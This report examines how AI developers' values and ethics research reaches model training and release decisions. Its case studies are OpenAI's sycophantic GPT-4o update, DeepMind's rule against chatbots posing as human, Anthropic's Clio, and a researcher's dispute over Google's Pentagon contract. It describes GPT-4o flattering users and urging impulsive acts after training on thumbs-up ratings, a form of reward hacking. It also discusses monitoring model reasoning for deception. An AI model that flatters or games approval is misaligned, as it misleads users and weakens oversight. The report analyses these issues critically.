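| Anthropic Institute | From March 2026 | Study AI's effects, inform the public and work with outsiders | Employs machine learning engineers; one founding hire links economics to training | Active |
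| Alignment | Still separate in November 2026 | Understand models' risks and keep them helpful, honest and harmless | It is the technical alignment team | Did not join the institute |
| Askell's team | Contributed to the constitution published in January 2026 | Shape and train Claude's character | Direct | No closure announced |

The alignment team and the team that studies models' internal computations stayed outside the institute. The new arrangement helps independence, because a team that measures how often Claude flatters people should not depend too heavily on the people who trained it. The institute has also promised to report candidly on what it learns. Because Clark is a co-founder, its findings may get attention that nine researchers could not get alone.

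However, the institute's main audience is the outside world, which could draw its staff away from the people who train Claude. A finding can be ready for the public long before a training team can use it. *The tiny team trying to keep AI from destroying everything*, a December 2025 episode of the podcast Decoder, discussed the difficulty the team already had, before the move, in getting its findings to influence products. Anthropic has said that what the institute learns will inform how the whole company acts, but the announcement does not describe a procedure for this.

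The announcement does include one explicit go-between. Shortly after Hitzig left OpenAI, Anthropic hired her to connect its economics work to "model training and development". Her experience with scoring criteria suits the role well. Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the paper that separates an operator's goals from society's, also joined to lead research on how AI could change the economy. The announcement names nobody to connect Societal Impacts to training. That team may not need a go-between, because its own researchers have experience with models, but it may also rely on personal contacts that a reorganization could disrupt.

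### Askell's place in training

Anthropic does its most influential values work outside its Societal Impacts team, in a team led by Amanda Askell that trains Claude to be honest and to have good character traits. Askell was also one of the two main writers of Claude's constitution, so she helps decide what Claude should be like and helps train it to be that way. An organization chart would put much of this work under model training, even though it requires decisions on questions that philosophers have argued about for centuries.

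The official description of the Alignment team also includes values, since the team's task is to keep models "helpful, honest, and harmless". Askell and several colleagues proposed these three qualities as a working definition of alignment in 2021. The qualities can conflict. The investor would probably find encouragement helpful, an honest answer might hurt him, and either could do harm. A technical researcher who measures the three qualities therefore has to rely on somebody's judgment of how to balance them.

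Askell's position removes the most obvious handover, because a person who writes a passage about honesty can see how training affects it and revise it. But the same people may share a blind spot. If a team believes a certain warmth is part of good character, it may write that into the specification, reward it in training and see nothing wrong with the result. Because Societal Impacts is separate, its researchers can help by examining conversations with real users and noticing if warmth has turned into flattery.

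Anthropic combines a philosopher who works on training with a separate group that observes the results. This division seems sensible, and none of the three companies has described a more direct path from moral judgment to training. It also depends a good deal on Askell. If she left, Anthropic would still have the constitution and her team, but it would need someone else who could argue about honesty with a philosopher and about training data with an engineer.

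### What organization charts cannot show

Outsiders can see which team each person is on, but not how closely people work together. Colleagues often collaborate without a reporting line between them. The Verge describes Anthropic's Societal Impacts team meeting in the office five days a week and spending much of its time in the company's cafeteria. If the people who train Claude eat there too, a conversation over lunch may help the two groups coordinate more than a formal meeting between departments. But a philosopher and an engineer may avoid each other even if they report to the same manager.

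Headcount is not much better as a measure of influence. Nine researchers who find the most serious flaw in a model could have more influence than fifty whose reports nobody reads. Headcount also doesn't measure access to data or computing power, which a values team needs to study conversations and test proposed rubrics. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team both staff and computing power, but the team lasted less than a year.

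Charts also leave out what happens when the groups disagree. The Next Web asks whether anyone at OpenAI will have the standing to say so the next time a model reaches a dangerous threshold. The same question applies to less serious problems. If the values staff believe that a model flatters people and the technical staff believe that it is ready, a chart may not show who decides whether to release it or what evidence would change that person's mind.

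For each release, companies could list which teams took part in the review, how many objected, who ruled on the objections and whether the model changed. They could do this without naming employees or giving away training methods. An entry might record, for example, that the model behavior team asked for two more weeks to fix flattery and got one week. Readers would learn more about coordination from that entry than from the job titles of everyone involved.

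## Cases in which a finding did or did not change a model or a decision

In May 2025, OpenAI explained how it had trained an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter ChatGPT users, what its testers had noticed before the launch and why it went ahead. It had withdrawn the update a few days earlier. Outsiders know most other cases only in outline, either from a company pleased with the result or from an employee who has quit.

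### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT's model on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that the model was behaving badly. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

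On April 29, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had tried to make the model's default personality more intuitive and had relied too much on short-term feedback. Three days later it published a much fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which disclosed that some of the company's own testers had doubts before the launch. The first post had not mentioned these doubts, so its readers would have concluded that OpenAI had made a mistake in training. Willison (2025), who had called the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

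OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's use of memory and more recent data. The new signal was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

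Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the existing reward scores a frank answer to the restaurant investor 2 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.8 points toward flattery. Any one change leaves the frank answer 1.2 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.4 points ahead, and training then pushes the model toward it. A philosopher reviewing the changes one by one would have missed this as easily as an engineer.

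OpenAI had seen cases where remembering a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that a matching user profile increases inappropriate agreement, which gives some reason to suspect a broader effect.

**The tests.** OpenAI put the update through its usual checks before the launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
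|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | How the model felt in use, judged partly against the Model Spec | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
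| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Nothing, because the release process had none | None |

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. The model would probably have scored well whether its advice had become better or only more pleasant. The hands-on testers were more independent because they judged the answers by their own understanding of the Model Spec.

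The testers' warning about GPT-4o was vague. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time, but the company had not told the testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, and they were probably noticing sycophancy without calling it that.

OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model echoes the user, but none of this work had become part of the release process. Some of it was already public when the update failed. A forum post from April 29, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), linked to OpenAI's report on emotional well-being among ChatGPT users and to a randomized trial with the MIT Media Lab. This research might not have caught the problem. People come to rely on a chatbot over weeks, but a release test has to finish in days, so someone would first have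 had to turn the findings into a short test.

OpenAI then had to choose between good test results and a few people's unease. It launched the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". It has not said who decided. The main evidence is the company's own account, which is fairly credible because it is embarrassing, but OpenAI did not publish the test results or the weights of the reward signals.

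Of the three ways that contact between values work and technical work can fail, this case mainly shows results not reaching people in a usable form. The testers had a feeling, but the decision-makers wanted a measurement, and the research on emotional reliance had no route into the release process. A useful handover might have been a hundred conversations in which the user is wrong and wants agreement, with a maximum acceptable rate of flattery. There is also some sign that nobody took up the question of whether the combined reward signals favored agreement. Staff had thought about sycophancy, but apparently nobody had the job of testing for it. Nothing suggests the third kind of failure, in which two teams duplicate each other's work.

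Better handovers would not have solved everything, because the decision-makers heard the testers' doubts and gave them less weight than the numbers. That may have been a reasonable rule, though it looks foolish in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and testers may have had similar doubts about ones that turned out fine. The company could find out how much to trust such doubts by asking testers to record their predictions before each launch and comparing them with the results.

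OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the user trial looks good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and said it would announce even small updates.

The promise about blocking launches matters most because it gives testers' doubts some formal weight in the decision to launch, though someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough to block one. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several default personalities. Offering that choice could easily make things worse for the restaurant investor, who would presumably choose the most encouraging personality.

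OpenAI has since developed some of the measurements it lacked, including tests of Model Spec compliance, which it published in 2026. The best evidence that its priorities have changed would be a decision to delay a launch because the model was too flattering, even though it had good results with users.

### Google's models and the pretense of being human

Iason Gabriel's work at Google DeepMind is part of the reason Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, which summarizes a Guardian profile.

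A chatbot learns to write like a person from the enormous amount of human writing it is trained on, and developers rarely program it to seem human. Users may then grow attached to it, trust it more than they should and tell it things they would otherwise keep private. A company that wants to prevent this has to train the model to behave differently, so a philosopher who objects to chatbots seeming human depends on the people who train them to make the change.

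This finding was probably easier to hand over than most, because a rater who knows nothing about the user can usually tell whether a model has claimed to have a childhood or a body. To tell whether a model has flattered the restaurant investor, the rater needs to know whether the restaurant is a bad investment. The simplicity of the rule may therefore have contributed as much to the success as how well Gabriel's team worked with the trainers.

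The public evidence is limited to a journalist's judgment that Gabriel's work contributed, with no date for the decision or name of whoever approved it. Helen King sets Google DeepMind's strategy for responsible AI, but she may not have decided this question. Google might also have adopted the rule without Gabriel, since Anthropic's constitution has a similar rule that Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

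Gabriel's team also gave technical staff a new way to think about alignment in a 267-page report on AI assistants, published in 2024. It treats alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. Christiano's definition of alignment has only two, the system and its operator. The extra parties help to identify who gains from a bad answer:

- If the model praises the investor's plan so that he keeps his subscription, the developer gains at the user's expense.
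- If it helps him hide the investment from his wife, he gains at someone else's expense.
- If it refuses to discuss money at all, the developer avoids blame and the investor gets no help.

An assistant trained to please its user may learn to flatter, which Gabriel calls "social reward hacking". In the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings as a rough measure of whether it had helped, and the model got better at earning them. Someone who had read the four-party account would at least have had a reason to ask whether the ratings measured users' interests or only their pleasure.

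It is harder to find evidence that the report changed how anyone trains Gemini. In March 2025, while Google was introducing several products that act on a user's behalf, it interviewed Gabriel about the subject for its Workspace newsletter, in *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025). The interview shows that Google was happy to present the work to its customers. Google's engineers may well have used the work too, but the interview is not much evidence that they did.

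### Clio, a tool other teams can use

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team built Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations one by one. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. An analyst might learn that many people are asking about family loans, for example, without seeing anyone's name or message.

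Other teams at Anthropic use Clio to see how well the company's safeguards and training are working. When Anthropic described the system in December 2024, it reported finding a network of accounts using Claude to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation had broken the rules, so a filter that checked each conversation separately would have missed the pattern. Anthropic removed the accounts. Clio also helped staff find harmless requests that the safety filters had wrongly flagged, such as job seekers asking for advice on their own résumés.

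Clio has an advantage over a report because the safeguards team can use it to answer its own questions, without waiting for a researcher to take an interest or needing to be persuaded that the result matters. The people who find a faulty filter may also have the authority to fix it, which would remove the step that went wrong at OpenAI.

The evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting its tool as useful. The spam network is a specific case in which a finding led to action. Clio's effect on training is less clear, because a team's use of Clio does not show how often the team has changed a training run as a result. Clio also cannot replace judgment about values. It could show that thousands of people ask Claude about investing in relatives' businesses, but not whether the advice was good or what happened to their savings.

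### Alex Turner and the Pentagon contract

In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), alignment researcher Alex Turner describes his attempt to stop Google from giving the US military its Gemini models without binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He warns readers that they cannot verify his characterizations and should weight them accordingly.

The Pentagon had been pressing AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models, and Anthropic had refused. Turner tried several ways of getting Google to hold out too:

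| Date in 2026 | What Turner did | Response, by his account |
|---|---|---|
| February 26 | Posted in a staff discussion channel | More than 125 heart reactions |
| Soon afterward | Organized a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist | About 250 signatures |
| March 9 | Asked Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon | Dean signed |
| March 17 | Proposed over lunch that Dean lead a body to review contracts | Dean did not take up the idea |
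| April 1 | Wrote to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, about a 25-page framework | Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it |
| Later in April | Sent them the framework, reminded them and offered to fly to London | One referred him to junior colleagues, but he never got an assessment from either |

On April 27, the press reported that Google had signed. Turner learned of the signing from a group chat and left the company on June 9.

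For the framework, Turner wrote contract language that would rule out targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, but allow uses such as missile defense. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business. The body could delay a contract by no more than 10 days. Google's leaders could overrule it, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would disclose any such decision. Turner also had experts in military and surveillance law read the draft.

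Turner says in the essay that nobody evaluated it. In a shorter article, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he is more exact and says that relatively junior staff did an initial review before the senior staff fell silent. The senior staff may have considered it without telling him, and he acknowledges that there could have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about.

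In a statement reported in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, Google spokesperson Jenn Crider said the company was proud to support national security. She said it still shared what she called a consensus in government and industry against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. Google later told the BBC that it reviews government contracts under a consistent process that includes its AI principles, and that employees have safe channels for raising concerns.

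The contract contains similar language, but critics say this language is not legally binding, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a lawyer quoted in Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), thinks the terms also require Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. If he is right, the people who negotiated the contract made a decision about values that the people who build safeguards would have to carry out.

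Turner makes a related technical argument. Google's safety plans rely partly on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, as Shah and Dragan have urged developers to do. Google's staff could not see that reasoning on a classified military network, and Turner expects that by default nobody there would be trained to monitor it. A technical team could have assessed this alignment point in his ethical objection even if it disagreed with him about weapons. The problem may be fixable, since the military could train its own monitors, but someone would need to raise it before the system is in use.

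Other reporting supports parts of Turner's account. An anonymous Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues still didn't know about the deal because the company had never clearly communicated it. Turner is the only source for the messages to Hassabis and the policy staff. His guess that Dean never threatened to resign has even less support. He infers it from the lack of binding terms in the contract, but Google could have refused such terms even if Dean had threatened to resign.

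Google's leadership, under chief executive Sundar Pichai, had authority over the contract. Turner never managed to reach Pichai. Dean and Hassabis have since left the positions they held then. According to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August to become chairman, and Dean left Google. Turner notes that no public information links Dean's departure to the contract.

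The GPT-4o testers' vague warning reached OpenAI's decision in time, but Turner's more detailed proposal apparently did not reach Google's. A usable finding is therefore not enough unless someone with authority must answer it by a set date. Even an answer might not have changed the outcome, because Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, so Google would have had to be willing to lose the contract.

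Google employees had stopped a military project in 2018. After thousands signed a petition and several resigned, the company chose not to renew its part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. In 2026, close to 600 employees had signed a letter when news of the likely deal leaked, but Google went ahead. Former staff told Nolan that layoffs had weakened employees' influence and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organize. The different outcomes seem to have depended more on employees' bargaining power than on the quality of their arguments.

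At about the same time, Google quietly withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon drone program, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web. Turner took this as a sign that Google's internal ethics review can sometimes stop a project, but he thinks such a review cannot do much about a contract that leaves Google unaware of how the military uses its models.

### Why the public hears about scandals and successes

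The four main cases became public for different reasons, and none of them is a random sample of what happens inside a developer:

| Case | Channel | Who had authority | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Hands-on testing before launch | Unnamed people who approved the launch | Two accounts by OpenAI |
| Human-likeness | Advice from an ethics team | Not public | A newspaper profile |
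| Clio | A shared tool | At least in part, the teams that use it | Anthropic's own descriptions |
| Pentagon contract | Petition, personal appeals and a written proposal | Google's leadership | Turner's account, partly supported by the press |

OpenAI had to explain itself because millions of people had seen the flattery. If the testers' doubts had stopped the launch, which would have been the best result for users, the company would have had little reason to write about it. Companies have a reason to publicize a tool that works or a philosopher who has influenced their products, but they gain nothing by announcing that they ignored a memo about a rubric and nobody noticed any harm.

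Journalists add to the imbalance because they consider a dispute over weapons more newsworthy than one over the wording of a rubric. Collections of incidents that rely on news reports then have the same imbalance. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, records Turner's resignation. Its AI-generated summary describes the contract as having no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance, and omits the non-binding language that Google cites in its defense.

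Selective publicity could greatly distort a reader's impression. Suppose that values staff at several companies produce 100 findings in a year. The companies act on 25 and ignore 75. Ignoring 70 of those does no visible harm, but ignoring the other 5 leads to scandals. If the public hears about 5 of the findings that were acted on, 4 of the scandals and 1 of the findings ignored without visible harm, companies will seem to act on half of all findings, when they act on a quarter. Ignoring a finding will also seem to lead to a scandal four times out of five, when it does so once in fifteen. These numbers are invented, but any similar pattern would mislead people in the same two ways.

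Employees could fill in some of the missing cases, but those who know the most often have reasons to keep quiet. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over its military contracts and gave a long interview to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She also told the BBC, as relayed by the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), that she is in principle barred from criticizing Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared retaliation. Google says it has strict policies against retaliation. Even if those policies work, few current employees would publicly describe an ignored finding about something as minor as a badly weighted rubric.

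## What staff have said in interviews

Researchers can keep an interviewee's name and employer secret, so staff who would never contact a journalist may tell them about an ordinary argument over a launch or a metric. Three interview studies published between 2019 and 2023 cover people who did ethics work at technology companies. The studies' examples come from products such as social media and business software rather than chatbots, but the people interviewed, like values researchers at AGI developers, had to persuade engineers to use their findings.

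For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd talked to people who "own" ethics, meaning in corporate language that they are responsible for it across several divisions, and attended meetings where such people compared notes. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed engineers, lawyers, product managers and others whose work directly affected AI products, but excluded people who only did research. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues mainly interviewed current and former ethics staff, but included four people who worked in machine learning without focusing on ethics.

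| Study | People interviewed | How the researchers found them | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17, from companies with over 1,000 employees | Not explained | Not listed; the answers cover how companies define and organize ethics work |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, from 19 organizations | Earlier interviewees recommended others | Roles, accountability, rewards, and what an ideal future would look like |
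| Ali and colleagues | 25, out of more than 150 contacted | A list of 85 professionals, then referrals and LinkedIn suggestions | Organizational barriers to ethics work |

### Advice without authority

Most ethics staff could advise a product team but not overrule it. They told Ali and colleagues that people were usually friendly and willing to help, but this did not give them a budget or a say in the launch. A former engineer said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when an ethical problem threatens a product. Several people told Rakova and colleagues that others listened to their concerns because they were senior, an advantage junior employees don't have.

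Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees also struggled to say where ethics belonged in a company, since legal, policy, safety and product design teams all had some claim to it. Some wondered whether to report to an executive who handles internal matters, such as the chief technical officer, or to one who deals with the outside world. The reporting line probably affects whether engineers see an ethics finding as part of their work or as public relations.

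A director at a large technology company gave Ali and colleagues a very different account. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because the company was well managed and ethical problems rarely surfaced. Academics had repeatedly and publicly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten acquaintances who were product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. This group is too small and informally chosen to generalize from, but a team can't pass its findings to product managers who don't know it exists.

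### Arriving too late

Product managers control the schedule, and many brought in ethics staff only after their team had trained a model and was about to launch it, when even a good suggestion would delay the launch. An ethics worker with a background in philosophy told Ali and colleagues that most of the resulting anger would disappear if the two groups talked much earlier. People who had joined a project at the design stage reported better experiences.

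Companies also tended to act late. Rakova and colleagues found that bad press was the most common reason for a company to act, and some staff used this to get attention by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, the investigative news organization, found out. Fourteen of the 26 people interviewed worked on these projects alone, and 11 did so on top of their official jobs. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had checked for bias in models being prepared for launch.

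According to Metcalf and colleagues, companies study each other's public failures but rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. An ethics worker at one company may therefore never hear how a counterpart elsewhere got a bad idea stopped.

### The demand for numbers

All three studies found that companies rewarded people for results such as revenue, clicks and new users, and that ethics staff had trouble expressing their work in those terms. One of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees said that ethics never makes money but can save a lot of it. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said they made the same argument to managers, telling them that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterward.

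This argument sets a high standard of proof. An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention had to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving its product alone than by making the product slower or harder to use. He told Ali and colleagues that he never saw evidence that concrete during his time there. The company kept the product as it was unless someone could prove future harm, so it went ahead with the launch whenever the harm was uncertain. Testers at OpenAI had a similar problem when the company gave their unease about GPT-4o less weight than good trial results.

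Engineers who received a tool for measuring fairness often asked what score they had to reach, and whether 80% or 85% would be enough. The question was reasonable, but the ethics staff often couldn't answer it because no law or agreed standard set a passing score. A training team could similarly ask how often a model may encourage someone like the restaurant investor before it counts as flattery.

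Some ethics staff changed their vocabulary. One told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This can work well when a fairer product is also better by the company's own measures, but it gives her no argument for changing a product that users like because it flatters them.

### Reliance on personal ties

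Ethics staff lacked formal authority, so they relied on people they knew. Rakova and colleagues found that whether someone could resolve a dispute often depended on their "network of high trust relationships". One interviewee who worked on user safety told Ali and colleagues that he looked for the most influential person on a team before presenting his results. Another described the tact needed to ask engineers for help: "You're supposed to ping them, but you can't ping them too much."

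Publication records also show that a few people account for much of the contact between fields, and staff described in interviews how reorganizations can break that contact. Companies reorganized their teams so often that one intern had three bosses in three months. He could not find out what his team had already tried. A reorganization could also end any relationship an ethics worker had spent months building.

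The work was also hard on the people who did it. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company told Ali and colleagues why he left. He expected to be the one who found a serious problem just before a launch, and he would have had no protection if he reported it. Women and people of color said they often felt obliged to speak up about harms that resembled their own experience, and that they met more hostility when they did.

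Formal procedures would make a company less dependent on such people, but the studies differ on how much these procedures help. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that required an assessment at the start of each project and sent sensitive cases to a committee. Most of them liked this arrangement. They thought a checklist can't fix a problem by itself but can bring in an expert who can. Metcalf and colleagues worry that a completed checklist persuades people that ethics "has been done". At a conference workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran, several groups wanted something stronger, the power to veto an AI system without being overruled.

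These views are fairly easy to reconcile on checklists. An engineer who both fills in and approves a checklist can use it in place of judgment, but not if certain answers send the project to someone else. Disagreement over a veto is harder to resolve, because the company would have to decide which employees' moral judgment is final.

### Trust in the AI safety community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) studies the part of the AI safety community with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It describes four ways this group develops and spreads ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. The group's members work in technology companies, universities and policy organizations, according to the abstract of a talk by Ahmed at Princeton CITP, a technology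 policy center, so its ideas reach people who make decisions.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on this work to propose a code of conduct for the field, and highlights the community's close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. The ethics staff also relied on trust, but had to earn it from one product team after another, whose members often did not share their concerns. A safety researcher may already have a reputation among new colleagues because they read her forum post years ago.

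The two groups also use different evidence. Ethics staff needed a metric, a legal risk or the threat of a newspaper story about a product that was in use or soon would be. Forecasts and theoretical arguments carry more weight in AI safety, where much of the concern is about systems that don't exist yet. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

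This may create a different difficulty for a values researcher at an AGI developer. Her finding might be ignored by a product manager with a deadline because it isn't quantified, or by an alignment team because nobody there knows her work. The proposed code would help with the second problem, since safety researchers would be expected to document their claims and share their materials publicly, so that an outsider can check a result without knowing who produced it.

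### Staff at AGI developers

Recent studies that include staff of AGI developers mostly cover other subjects. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), including seven research scientists at leading AI companies and four who had left such companies. The interviews were about AI that can do AI research, which 20 of the 25 considered one of the most severe and urgent risks.

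Every interviewee still at these companies said they regularly discussed the subject at work and that the company encouraged this. One was impressed that leaders raised the worries themselves. In 2019, by contrast, many people told Rakova and colleagues that their companies could treat responsible AI as a "taboo topic". The difference may have as much to do with the subject as with the date, because these companies also want to build self-improving AI. Their leaders may be less eager to discuss whether a popular product flatters its users.

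University researchers described the opposite pressure. One said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Someone who moves from a university to an AGI developer to do values work may therefore have learned to be skeptical of the scenarios her new colleagues are preparing for.

*Studying People to Study AI* looks more directly at contact between disciplines. It draws on a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly through a conference for both fields, and on 17 interviews. Technical researchers reported collaborating across disciplines less often than those who study society or governance. They also saw less advantage in studying people instead of using methods such as automated benchmarks.

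Part of the reason is practical. Respondents rated lack of time as the greatest obstacle to research with human participants, followed by lack of money. One dropped a planned $300,000 study of how people work with AI after losing a grant. Another said a purely computational paper costs under $1,000. An AGI developer can easily afford $300,000, but it may not want to delay a model for the months such a study takes. The only one of the 17 interviewees who worked in industry complained that people have an "obsession with a single metric".

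Two other projects came closer to daily work inside a developer. For *PolicyPad* (2025), researchers spent 15 weeks observing 19 online workshops that OpenAI helped organize, in which nine mental health experts drafted and voted on rules for how a model should answer people in distress. The researchers could watch disagreements as they happened, but the experts were outside advisers, not the staff who would train a model on the rules.

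Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 about how AI had changed their jobs. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, employees now often ask Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague, which leaves fewer chances for mentorship and collaboration. A trainer who asks Claude what a clause of the constitution means may get a good answer quickly, but the person who wrote the clause never finds out that it was unclear.

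### Obstacles for technical staff

Technical alignment staff would face several of the same obstacles. Launch dates put pressure on tests for deception as well as tests for bias, and reorganizations separate alignment researchers from their contacts as easily as they do ethicists. Safety staff at OpenAI and Google also have no general power to stop a release or a contract. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government that found significant concern among workers at leading AI companies about the safety of their work.

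The trouble with numbers also arises outside ethics. Field and colleagues asked about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response if an AI system crosses them. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that originally worried people. An ethics worker who must choose between 80% and 85% has much the same problem. Neither group has a good answer, so the two could usefully work on it together.

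Technical staff have some advantages. They usually share training and vocabulary with the engineers they need to persuade, and many can run experiments to support their objections. Their work is also more likely to be part of their official job, whereas the volunteers in Rakova and colleagues' study had trouble fitting theirs into performance reviews.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees who report problems, surveyed staff at leading AI developers. Most did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with AIWI's founder. About half were not confident that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious concern. Values researchers and technical alignment researchers could help each other make that judgment, if they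 knew whom to ask.

### Who agreed to talk

The samples are small, and the people in them chose to take part. Ali and colleagues interviewed at most one in six of the people they contacted, and Field and colleagues about one in seven. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people, so even with a random sample, the share of such staff who worked alone could plausibly have been anywhere from about 35% to 70%. They found people through recommendations, so friends with similar complaints may be overrepresented.

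The direction of this bias is unclear. Ali and colleagues told people they wanted to hear about barriers, which would attract those who had faced some. But many people declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers, and they may have had the worst experiences. AGI developers have used similar restrictions. The Information reports that until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep their vested equity.

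The three older studies also contain little about AGI developers. The companies in Ali and colleagues' study had at least about 6,000 employees, so OpenAI and Anthropic were too small at the time to be included. Some interviewees may have worked at Google or Microsoft, but the researchers withheld employers' names to protect the interviewees. Withholding the names made the interviews possible, but it also prevents readers from comparing companies or noticing when two complaints are about the same manager.

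AIWI has designed another anonymous survey with Coventry University, for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what stops people from speaking up and how companies evaluate the concerns they raise. The results should be more informative about AGI developers than the older interviews, though mainly about serious warnings and less about routine handovers. To study those handovers, a researcher could separately interview the person who wrote a clause on flattery and the person who trained a model on it, and ask each what the clause was supposed to do.
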